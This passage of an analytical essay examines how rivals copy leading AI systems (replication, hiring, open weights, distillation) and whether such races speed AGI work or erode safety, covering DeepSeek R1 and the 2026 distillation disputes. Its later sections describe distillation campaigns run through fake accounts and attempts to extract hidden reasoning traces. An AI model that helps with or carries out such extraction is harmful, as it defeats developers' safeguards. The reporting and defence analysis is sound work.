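# Races to copy leading AI systems: their effect on work toward AGI and on safety

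## The question, its terms and the steps of the argument

A race to copy a leading AI system begins when one organisation shows a system much better than anything else available, and other organisations try to rebuild it, train their own systems on its outputs, or build something better. One worry is that such races strengthen the incentive to work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The other is that they take time, money and attention away from safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm.

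A frontier system is one of the most capable AI systems at a given date. The leader is the developer with the best system, and a follower is a developer trying to match it. The gap is how far a follower trails the leader in ability at one moment, and the lag is how long the follower takes to reach a level the leader has already reached. Replication means producing a system with roughly the same abilities as someone else's, by any method, even if its internals are completely different.

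"Frontier" is a relative term in this usage, so a system drops out of the frontier as better ones appear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term in a similar way. California's legislators needed a definition they could enforce, so they set a fixed threshold. As the National Law Review summarises the law, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The difference matters here because a follower that acquires most of a leader's abilities with much less computation might stay under California's threshold while being very near the frontier in the relative sense.

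### How developers make a large model

A present-day AI system is built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers called weights or parameters. Developers set these numbers through training rather than by hand. Bengio and colleagues describe the stages of building a system. Developers first collect and clean training data, an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pre-training, the model processes the data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with further examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Finally, they add other software, such as a chat window, web access and filters for harmful content. Acquiring the resources to build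 a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A rival can copy each of these ingredients separately. It can gather similar data, buy or rent similar chips, and learn the training method from published papers or from people who have used it. It can also shorten the later tuning through distillation, which means training its own "student" model to imitate the answers of the leader's stronger "teacher" model. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so, as Bengio and colleagues point out, it cannot directly advance the state of the art, though it can spread advanced abilities faster. Sometimes the leader makes this copying unnecessary by releasing a model with open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. These routes differ greatly in cost and speed.

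Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from causing harm or people from misusing it. The developer builds some into the weights by training the model to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, like a filter on its answers or a team that monitors accounts for misuse. A follower who obtains only the weights gets none of the outside measures, and one who trains a new model on the original's outputs gets only the safeguards the new model happens to pick up.

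### What counts as AGI

AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, defined it in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that equals or surpasses the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) uses a lower standard, the "well-educated adult", and scores AI systems from 0 to 100% using versions of the tests that psychologists give to people.

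Whether existing systems count as AGI depends on which of these definitions one picks. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the systems that researchers scored in 2025 do not meet the well-educated-adult standard. They did very well on knowledge but badly on some basic abilities, notably storing long-term memories, and the standard requires them to match a well-educated adult on every ability. Yet Rendall and colleagues note that a few researchers think AGI is already here. Others would drop the comparison with humans altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) includes the objection that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it would not show generality.

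Disagreement about what AGI means is less of a problem for a question about incentives than it might seem. What a developer does depends on what it believes it is working toward and what it thinks getting there first would be worth, and it may hurry even if it is wrong about both. The vagueness matters more when people speak of a race *to* AGI, because a race needs a defined end point.

### Where the question came from

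An early and blunt version of the worry concerned the founding of a rival lab rather than the copying of a product. In the mid-2010s, when London's DeepMind was widely regarded as the most advanced AI lab, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a billion-dollar nonprofit, partly out of fear of what DeepMind might build. Hoffman (2017), in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, argued that they had made the danger they feared worse, and split the argument into two cases.

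The first case assumes that DeepMind and OpenAI were doing research that leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. With a comfortable lead, DeepMind could have stopped to check its work when it came near something dangerous, but it could not do so with a credible competitor close behind. Each team might also fear the other's carelessness more than its own, so if one skipped some safety work to get there first, the other might notice and rush too. On this view, OpenAI made matters worse by regularly publishing its results, because this helped other groups catch up, including some that might care less about safety.

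Hoffman thought it more likely at the time that the research was not on the path to superintelligence. If so, the harm was that it diverted money, time and people. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had just made its biggest grant ever, to OpenAI, in return for a board seat for its executive director. The grant was larger than its recent grants to four organisations working on long-run AI risk combined. The arrangement also took up some of the director's time, and Hoffman expected that newcomers who wanted to work on safety would now go to a laboratory that mostly worked on making AI more capable.

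Both parts of the present question, the race and the diversion, had already come up in 2017, but the evidence was thin. Apart from the grant, Hoffman offered no measurements, and the argument about racing relies on the assumption that AI might at some threshold start improving itself faster than people can correct it. Hoffman acknowledged that if progress stays gradual, there may be plenty of time to fix mistakes.

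OpenAI shared part of the worry. In its Charter, it warned that the final stage of AGI development might become a race that left developers too little time to make their systems safe. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. But OpenAI also held that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence on how AGI affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. A developer that reasons this way has a safety argument for keeping up with its rivals, and its rivals can use the same argument.

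The question took its present form in 2020, prompted by GPT-3, a language model much larger than its predecessors, which OpenAI presented that May. Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, compared the model's cost with the budgets of large technology companies. GPT-3 had cost an estimated $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in labour, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital equipment. They could easily afford $1 billion for a model a hundred times bigger, and lacked only executives who believed it would pay. Jones thought GPT-3 would convince them and set off such projects at Google, Facebook and others within months. Nine months later, none of them had publicised anything near that size. On this account, seeing that the leader's system works is enough for rivals to follow, even without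 its code or weights.

On 11 August 2020 a member of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, asked whether OpenAI's work would unintentionally increase the danger of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. One reason to think so was that impressive results would draw many people into making AI more capable, some out of wonder and some out of fear for their jobs. But the same results might also alert people to the dangers and bring them into safety research.

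One reply asked what "increase" was being compared with, and that difficulty remains. The comparison could be with a world in which OpenAI's researchers had vanished, one in which they had found jobs elsewhere, or one in which the organisation survived with a different mission. The questioner settled on a world without OpenAI in which its researchers still existed. Such an alternative course of events is called a baseline, and the choice of baseline can reverse the answer. For example, a follower might assign two hundred engineers to reproduce a leader's model. This adds people to AI research if they would otherwise have been improving a search engine, but it may slow that research if they would otherwise have been trying original routes to AGI.

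### The argument in four steps

The case that copying races bring AGI closer and make it more dangerous runs as follows.

1. One developer demonstrates a markedly better system, and this prompts others to copy it.
2. The copying, or the expectation of it, changes how much the leader and the followers stand to gain from research.
3. The changed incentives speed up work toward AGI.
4. Faster and closer competition leads developers to take fewer precautions.

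Each of these steps can fail while the others hold. Rivals may conclude that a demonstration is a dead end or too expensive to copy, and carry on as before. Or they may copy it eagerly and so make research less attractive. Jones considered this second possibility. No patent or similar right protects a trained model, so if many companies build one, competition drives the profit toward zero, and a company that expects little profit is less likely to spend $1 billion. Jones doubted that this would deter companies while there was still so much human work for AI to replace, but the objection remains plausible.

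Stronger incentives do not necessarily bring AGI closer. Five companies may each spend heavily to make the same discovery, or they may work on making existing abilities cheaper.

The standard worry about precautions is that competition can weaken each company's incentive to develop AI responsibly by strengthening its incentive to develop AI quickly. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, made this argument in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They noted that it assumes it pays to be first, which is often untrue because a company that enters a market late can use the front-runner's research and learn from its mistakes. If AI turns out to be like that, companies have less reason to cut corners for speed.

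Competition can also increase investment in safety. In the economic model of *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a provider sells access to an AI model to firms that build products on it, and more competition among those firms generally leads to more safety investment. This is a limited counterexample to the claim that competition always erodes safety. The competing firms are the provider's customers, whereas the worry is about competition between AI developers, and the economic model leaves out catastrophic risks.

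Some steps of the argument can hold even if others fail, so rejecting the claim about speed does not settle the claim about safety. A leader that sees a follower closing in may shorten its safety testing even if the industry as a whole moves no faster than it otherwise would. The kind of diversion Hoffman described does not require acceleration either.

### Three activities that people call racing

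Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "race", which people use to mean matching a rival's product, overtaking the rival, or trying to reach AGI before anyone else.

A firm that distils a leader's model to sell a cheaper chatbot is matching the leader, and may have no wish to get ahead and no interest in AGI. Overtaking is harder because the follower must find something the leader has not found, which it can't do by imitation alone. Askell and colleagues describe this sort of competition as a perpetual race, in which companies try to stay technologically ahead of one another without any particular endpoint. They add that the incentive to hurry is strongest when the gap is small.

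Trying to reach AGI first is different again. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define an actor as racing to AGI if its decisions about AI development are driven primarily by the goal of speeding up its own work to get there before others. They argue that a race has a clearly defined goal state, so there is no such thing as a GDP race. Since AGI is a blurry finish line, they instead use a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to make complete world domination possible. If no such advantage is available, losing is much less frightening, because the loser can catch up later.

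By this strict standard, there may be considerable competition but little racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way, although the rhetoric had shifted in that direction. In 2024 a US congressional commission had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they feared that American policy might provoke it to do so.

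Evidence about one of these activities may not apply to the others. A cheap imitation that appears within weeks of the original shows that matching is easy, but it doesn't show whether its maker could have got there first or would want to. One activity can still lead to another. A follower that has caught up has the chips and trained staff to try to go further, and a leader that has been caught has a reason to seek a new advantage. How often this happens depends partly on how hard it is to catch up.

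## How a leading system is copied, at what cost and how quickly

A leading laboratory helps its rivals just by showing its system. Until then, a rival has to work out which lines of research are promising, and most aren't. Suppose a laboratory has five ideas for giving a model some new ability, each costs $10 million to try, and exactly one works. If it tries them in random order, it will spend $30 million on average. Once a competitor shows the ability and reveals which idea it used, the cost falls to $10 million. The real saving is probably larger, because a laboratory that can't be sure any of its ideas will work may never start.

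Demonstrating a leading system usually gives competitors useful information about how to build a similar one. GPT-3 showed that a familiar design, made much larger and trained on more text, picked up abilities that nobody had trained it for. In September 2024 OpenAI presented o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The company withheld most of the details but said it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. It also published charts showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think, so competitors could see that both were worth spending money on.

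How much time this saves is hard to establish, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the leader had kept quiet. One researcher's best guess is that knowing GPT-3 existed brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on large language models by six months, with a plausible range of one to eighteen months. The guess combines the effects of inside knowledge, the published paper and the excitement that followed. Prior interest also seems to have mattered. DeepMind was already looking at larger language models and had one better than GPT-3 within seven months, while Google, which had paid less attention, took about eighteen.

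### Rebuilding from published work

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, was the first well-known attempt to slow copying by holding a model back. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version, saying that people might misuse the full one, for instance to mass-produce fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. The delay was meant to give OpenAI and others time to look for misuse. In August, three months before OpenAI released the full model, two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size, which they had built from OpenAI's published description using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

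GPT-3 was much harder to copy. Training it took roughly a hundred times as much computation, and OpenAI released no smaller versions, only paid access to the model on its own servers. Meta was the first developer to deliberately replicate it and publish the result, a model called OPT-175B, in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3's publication.

| | GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | OPT-175B (Meta, May 2022) |
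|---|---|---|
| Computing cost of the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Computing cost including trials and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Duration of the project | 92 days | 78 days |

One researcher made these estimates in 2022. The brackets give the range the researcher thought 90% likely to contain the true cost. The estimate for GPT-3's final run is more than double the $5 million Jones used two years earlier, though Jones's figure is just inside the range.

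Meta's final training run cost about a seventh of OpenAI's, but most of that saving had little to do with imitation and would have been possible even if OpenAI had kept every secret. Meta used a newer generation of Nvidia chips, which cost about the same to rent and could be up to six times as efficient for this work. It also seems to have used more of its chips' theoretical speed, 47% against OpenAI's 21%.

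OPT-175B scored about 2% worse than GPT-3 on average across 14 standard benchmarks, which just met the researcher's threshold for a successful replication. But it later became clear that OPT-175B was probably much weaker overall, so by a stricter standard replication took longer than 23 months. Developers who weren't trying to copy GPT-3 exactly reached its level sooner. By September 2022 there were 13 models roughly similar to GPT-3, nearly all from large technology companies or partnerships with plenty of money for computing. As far as anyone knows, no university, very small company or independent group had built one alone.

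One independent group had tried. EleutherAI, a collective made up mostly of volunteers, set out to replicate GPT-3 and by February 2022 had a model with 20 billion parameters, against GPT-3's 175 billion. Its experience gives some idea of what each missing ingredient costs a follower, although the figures are again educated guesses:

- **Code.** If OpenAI had published its training code, EleutherAI would have finished about two months earlier (the plausible range is one to six months). Meta, with more experienced engineers, would have gained about two weeks (one to six weeks).
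- **Data.** Having to gather and clean its own training text cost EleutherAI about four weeks (one to ten).
- **Settings.** OpenAI did publish its main training settings, such as how large a correction the algorithm makes at each step. EleutherAI could not afford to search for good settings of its own, so it largely reused OpenAI's and saved perhaps two weeks. For a model like GPT-3, knowing all the settings saves around 8% of the computing bill (1 to 20%).

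The same missing code therefore delayed the less skilled team about four times as long. A crude calculation suggests that a follower can also use money to make up for a good deal of inexperience. At 2022 prices, a group with $1 million for computing could only just have trained a model like GPT-3. It would have had to own its hardware, run its chips at half their theoretical speed and spend no more than half its budget on trials and failures. Only the top laboratories could do all that. With $10 million, a group could have trained the model on rented chips running at 30% of their theoretical speed, even if it lost four-fifths of its computation to trials and mistakes. Four people with two years' relevant experience between them might have managed it.

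Research unrelated to copying made it even easier. In March 2022 DeepMind published evidence that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. A developer who followed this advice could match GPT-3 with a third of the computation and a model of about 15 billion parameters.

Old code and weights mattered less to the leading companies, which already had their own. The same researcher was 90% confident that late publication of training code sped up these companies' next large models by no more than a month. Restricting access to a model can also backfire by prompting others to copy it. Meta and BigScience, the international project behind a model called BLOOM, built their versions partly because OpenAI's restrictions kept outside researchers from studying large models properly. French public agencies provided more than $3 million for BLOOM's computing.

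GPT-3 may be a poor guide to how fast other systems spread. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 appeared in April 2022, and by August anyone could download Stable Diffusion, a system with similar abilities. It needed only about a sixth as much computation as GPT-3. The cost of computing seems to be the best single predictor of how long a copy takes, at least when the leading developer does not release its weights.

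### Hiring people and borrowing weights

Papers leave out much of what a team learns by doing the work, including nearly everything that failed. A researcher at one industrial laboratory thought that a team learning from scratch might use ten times as much computation on experiments as on the final training run. People who have already trained a similar model can skip many of those experiments, so hiring them is a way to copy a system without seeing its code. For example, former OpenAI employees, including several of GPT-3's creators, founded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2021. One outsider guessed that Anthropic had matched GPT-3 within about six months. If so, it did this nearly a year before Meta. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the guess, and Anthropic also needed investors to pay for the chips.

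A follower that starts from open weights skips pre-training, the most expensive stage, and only has to train the model further for its own purposes. Early evidence suggested that this did little to advance the frontier. One guess was that wide access to OPT-175B and BLOOM would speed up progress on particular tasks by about two weeks and would hardly affect the more basic abilities that come from pre-training with more data and computation. But both models were already weak when they were released. An open model close to the frontier is a much better starting point, especially for a follower that can also train on a stronger model's answers.

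### Learning from the leader's answers

Distillation is simple in principle. The follower sends the teacher model a large number of questions, stores the answers, and trains its student model to produce the same ones. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step gives every possible next token a probability. Training penalises the student whenever it gives a low probability to the token the teacher chose:

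L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

Here x is the question, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives each token, given the question and the tokens before it. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the penalty L. At a probability of 0.01, it adds about 4.6. The algorithm adjusts the student's weights to make L as small as possible over all the answers. In the original version of the technique, the student also learns from the probabilities the teacher gave to the tokens it did not choose. These probabilities carry more information than the text alone, but a company selling access to a model usually shows customers only the text.

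The formula looks much like the one for ordinary pre-training, but the text comes from a system that already does the task well, so the student doesn't have to find a good method by trial and error. The most valuable text is often the reasoning a model writes before its answer, because it shows the student how to reach that answer. A follower can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts, or write large numbers of exercises for the student to practise on, as Anthropic describes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026).

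Distillation is legitimate in itself, and developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The disputes are about companies that distil a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of use.

### How DeepSeek and others copied o1

As a precaution against copying, OpenAI showed o1's users only a summary of the model's reasoning, and it cited competitive advantage as one reason for doing so. Even so, the Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model in November 2024, two months after o1 first appeared. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released the finished version, R1, with open weights and a paper explaining how it had made the model.

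DeepSeek started with V3, a large model it had already built, and gave it problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. The model wrote several solutions to each problem. A program checked the final answers, and the training algorithm then made the solutions that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% without anyone showing it how to reason, and its reasoning grew longer as training went on. This first version's writing was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples and then trained it further in several stages. The resulting model, R1, scored 79.8% on the same competition, against 79.2% for the full version of o1 that OpenAI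 had released in December.

DeepSeek's model came four months after o1 first appeared in September and about six weeks after the full version. These figures may overstate the lead, since DeepSeek had presumably begun work on reasoning before then.

DeepSeek's paper disclosed more than OpenAI had when it launched o1. Many researchers had guessed that OpenAI was using an elaborate search through possible steps, or a second model to judge each step. DeepSeek reported that it had tried both approaches without success, which saved other researchers the effort. Within days, graduate students at Berkeley showed the same kind of improvement on a simple number game, using a small open model and less than $30 of computing.

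DeepSeek also used R1 to train several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, scored 47.0%. For a small model, then, copying a stronger one was cheaper and more effective than repeating the reinforcement learning.

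In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues needed far fewer examples. They collected 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by one of Google's Gemini models, and used them to train an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba for 26 minutes on 16 chips. The trained model scored 56.7% on the AIME, up from 26.7% before training and above the 44.6% that OpenAI had reported for the first version of o1. The training cost very little because Alibaba had already paid for the pre-training and Google for the Gemini model. The new model still scored below the Gemini model, which got 60%. The competition has so few questions that this difference means little by itself, but it is what one would expect from imitation.

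R1's own cost was disputed. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $5.6 million, and later gave $294,000 as the additional cost of turning V3 into R1. DeepSeek said in its V3 report that the first figure excludes earlier research and experiments, but many people repeated it as the total cost. In a September 2026 joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it excludes the true cost of data taken from American models. DeepSeek had earlier denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that its training data included web pages containing text written by OpenAI's models.

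### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, measures the lag by combining scores on many benchmarks into a single index. It takes a follower's model, finds when a leading model first reached the same score, and counts the months in between. In October 2025 it reported that open-weight models were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. In January 2026 it reported that Chinese models had been on average seven months behind American ones since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

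These figures are slightly hard to reconcile, since most of the best open-weight models by then were Chinese. This is probably partly because the open-weight group includes American models, such as Meta's, which were close to the frontier for some of the period. The mismatch also shows how much an average depends on the models and dates included.

The method also relies on release dates, and a leader may have had its model for months before releasing it. DeepMind took seven months to pass GPT-3 with Gopher, which it finished in December 2020 but did not announce until a year later. A follower can also concentrate on the skills that well-known benchmarks test, so it may look closer to the leader than it would on unfamiliar work. Distillation makes this worse if the follower chooses the questions it puts to the leader's model with those benchmarks in mind.

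A follower can stay the same number of months behind the leader while the gap in ability grows. If some measure of ability doubles every eight months, a follower eight months behind scores half as high as the leader. If progress speeds up so that the measure doubles every four months, the same eight-month lag means the follower scores a quarter as high.

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost all of them. The difference was small in some subjects and largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. A single figure for the lag between Chinese and American models hides this variation, which can also favour a Chinese model. In September 2026 Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, from the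 Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled its own Claude Mythos in hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Both sources had an interest in the result, because the government wanted American models to prevail and Anthropic was campaigning against distillation.

### The distillation disputes of 2026

By 2026 the leading American developers were regularly complaining that others were distilling their models without permission. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* covers two early cases. Google reported that a single campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 requests. In a memo to Congress, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models.

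On 23 February Anthropic published much larger numbers. It said that three Chinese companies had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Most of the requests concerned programming, reasoning and software tool use. Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from technical traces, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

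In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's AI laboratory, Qwen, had held nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June through 25,000 fake accounts, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation aimed at Claude's reasoning, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). ClawBeat's article summarizes findings from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

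The three US agencies, NSA, CISA and the FBI, had issued their advisory on 8 September, two days before that report. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew. They also said that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy.

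This last claim matters most for the cost of catching up, but the evidence for it is weak. The agencies infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how hard the companies tried but not how much they gained. The dates in their account of DeepSeek are also a problem. They say DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but most of those models came out after R1. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, for example, and GPT-5 in August, which is late even for the period the agencies give. DeepSeek kept updating both R1 and V3 during 2025, so the agencies may be describing later versions. The original R1 could have learned from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which the agencies also list, but neither was a reasoning model like o1.

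OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September, as reported in CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). OpenAI first noticed suspicious activity on 1 July and saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by the time it stopped the operation on 28 July. The operators wanted the reasoning that OpenAI hides from its customers. OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot carried out a "core cluster" of the activity and that it was unsure whether the rest was connected. It cited security reasons for not publishing evidence for the attribution.

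Chinese commentators rejected the charges. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, who formerly headed a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calling distillation a widely used way of compressing models and accusing Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Distillation is widely used, but that does not address the complaint about fake accounts. A better objection concerns how much the distillation contributed. When American officials said in July that Moonshot had distilled Claude to make its Kimi K3 model, independent researchers replied that the evidence was missing, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations, as Shen reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026). In their later advisory, the agencies repeated the accusation and named Claude Fable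 5 as the source. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can distil a competitor's model and still have good ideas of its own.

### What the counts leave out, and what the defences cost

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much ability was transferred, because an exchange may be a one-line reply or many pages of reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues more than doubled a model's score in a mathematics competition with 1,000 well-chosen examples, so DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges might have helped a great deal, or hardly at all if most were repetitive or went unused. Some of the exchanges may not have been for training. The NSA, CISA and FBI note, for instance, that MiniMax used Claude for its own programming work. The companies might also have reached the same level without Claude, but later or at greater expense.

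Measuring what distillation contributed would require training the same model twice, with and without the teacher's outputs. Outsiders can't do this for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's models, but American developers have run related experiments on students of their own. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) gives Anthropic's results on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix faults in real software. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%. According to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026), OpenAI also found that students trained on the exact reasoning beat those trained on summaries in programming and defensive security. So hiding the reasoning makes a copy worse, but a student that sees only summaries can still do well.

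For this reason, the defences concentrate on protecting the reasoning. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported early evidence that new measures had cut the data distillers harvested by 90 to 99%. In OpenAI's tests, the success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, O'Shei reports. The companies measured these large reductions on their own systems. The reductions are in how much text gets out, and the effect on the copies could be much smaller. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that some defences that look effective immediately after distillation fail once the follower trains its model further.

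The defences also cost the leader money. 许 reports that Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts and turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, which it described as meaningful revenue. Some legitimate developers have had to rewrite their software to work with the new restrictions, which also block a small number of harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledged that a company in its position has a reason to do nothing, because distillers are paying customers. It has urged other developers to adopt similar defences, since a follower that can't get what it wants from Claude can use a less protected model instead.

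## What the threat of being copied does to research incentives

Anthropic turned away paying customers to make Claude harder to copy, so it presumably expects a longer lead to be worth more than the lost sales. But a longer lead wouldn't necessarily make it do more research. A company that nobody can copy keeps earning from its last breakthrough and may be in no hurry to make another, while a company whose rivals copy everything immediately has little reason to make breakthroughs at all. Economists studied this problem long before today's AI companies existed, mostly for factories and patents, and much of their answer depends on how long copying takes.

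### A leader that nobody can copy

A firm's incentive to innovate depends on how much an innovation would add to its profit, which can be small even when the profit is large. Suppose a developer earns 12 a year when its best model is two steps ahead of any rival's, 10 when it is one step ahead, and 1 when a rival has a model just as good. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. A developer that is one step ahead already has most of the customers and can charge them high prices, so a second step adds little. When two developers are level, each has to cut its price to keep its customers.

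If nobody can copy anything, a leader that is one step ahead gains only 2 a year by taking another step. An outsider that now earns nothing would gain 10 by reaching that step first, because it would then be one step ahead of the present leader. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this comparison in 1962. The leader's weaker incentive is now called the replacement effect, because most of what the leader would earn from the new product replaces what it already earns.

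Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, discuss Arrow's argument alongside one that Gilbert and Newbery published in 1982. Suppose the leader knows that the outsider will take the next step if the leader doesn't. The leader then chooses between earning 12 a year and falling behind. If a firm that has fallen behind earns nothing, the step is worth 12 a year to the leader and only 10 to the outsider. A leader that would move slowly if it felt safe may therefore outspend everyone when it expects a rival to overtake it. This argument is strongest when one firm's success shuts the other out, as a patent can. It is weaker in AI, where two developers can reach the same ability by different routes and both sell it.

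### What a copy changes

Now suppose a rival copies the leader's current model, and the leader's profit falls from 10 to 1 a year. Another step would bring its profit back to 10, so the step now adds 9 a year instead of 2. Economists call this stronger incentive to do research the escape-competition effect.

The developer collects the full 9 only if its new lead lasts a year. If a rival copies the new model after three months, the developer collects 2.25, and if the rival copies it at once, the developer collects nothing. Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian economist, worried about this last case. He argued in the 1940s that intense competition can discourage innovation by eliminating the innovator's reward. Governments grant patents largely to prevent this.

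Copying can therefore raise the incentive to do research or destroy it, depending on how long the developer's lead lasts. Over a single year, the break-even lead in this example is 81 days, because 9 a year for 81 days comes to about 2, the amount the uncopied leader would gain. Copying compares less favourably over a longer period, because the uncopied leader collects its extra 2 every year. Over five years that makes 10, and the copied developer would have to hold its lead for more than thirteen months to match it with one new step.

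How long the lag must be to reward research also depends on what the research costs. If the next step costs 3, a developer that has lost its lead recovers the money only if the new lead lasts at least four months. If the step costs 9, the new lead must last at least a year.

The threat of copying can change a leader's research plans well before anyone has copied anything. A leader that expects a copy next spring knows its profit will soon fall from 10 to 1 whatever it does, so it has less present profit to protect and the replacement effect is already weaker.

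### Innovation one step at a time

The example covers one decision by one developer. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models two firms that make such decisions indefinitely. At any moment the firms are level or one of them leads. A firm that spends more on research makes breakthroughs more often, but doubling the pace costs four times as much. A follower has to catch up before it can lead. It catches up through its own research or by copying the leader for free, and chances to copy arrive at random at an average rate h. If h is 4 a year, a follower that does no research takes three months on average to catch up.

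In the simplest version, no firm can get more than one step ahead. The pace x at which each of two level firms makes breakthroughs then satisfies

x²/2 + (r + h)x = G/β

where r is the interest rate, G is the extra profit from being ahead rather than level, and β sets the cost of research. The copying rate h sits next to the interest rate because it has the same effect: a lead that may end any day is worth less, just as money that arrives later is worth less. Raising h always lowers x, so faster copying makes each level firm do less research.

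So far this supports Schumpeter, but copying also lets the follower catch up sooner, so the firms are level more often. While one firm leads, the industry's best technology stands still, because the leader can't go further and the follower is only catching up. When the firms are level, both try to push the frontier forward.

The profits from the example show how these two effects combine. In the table, a follower earns nothing, the interest rate is 5%, and research at a pace of one breakthrough a year costs 4.5 a year.

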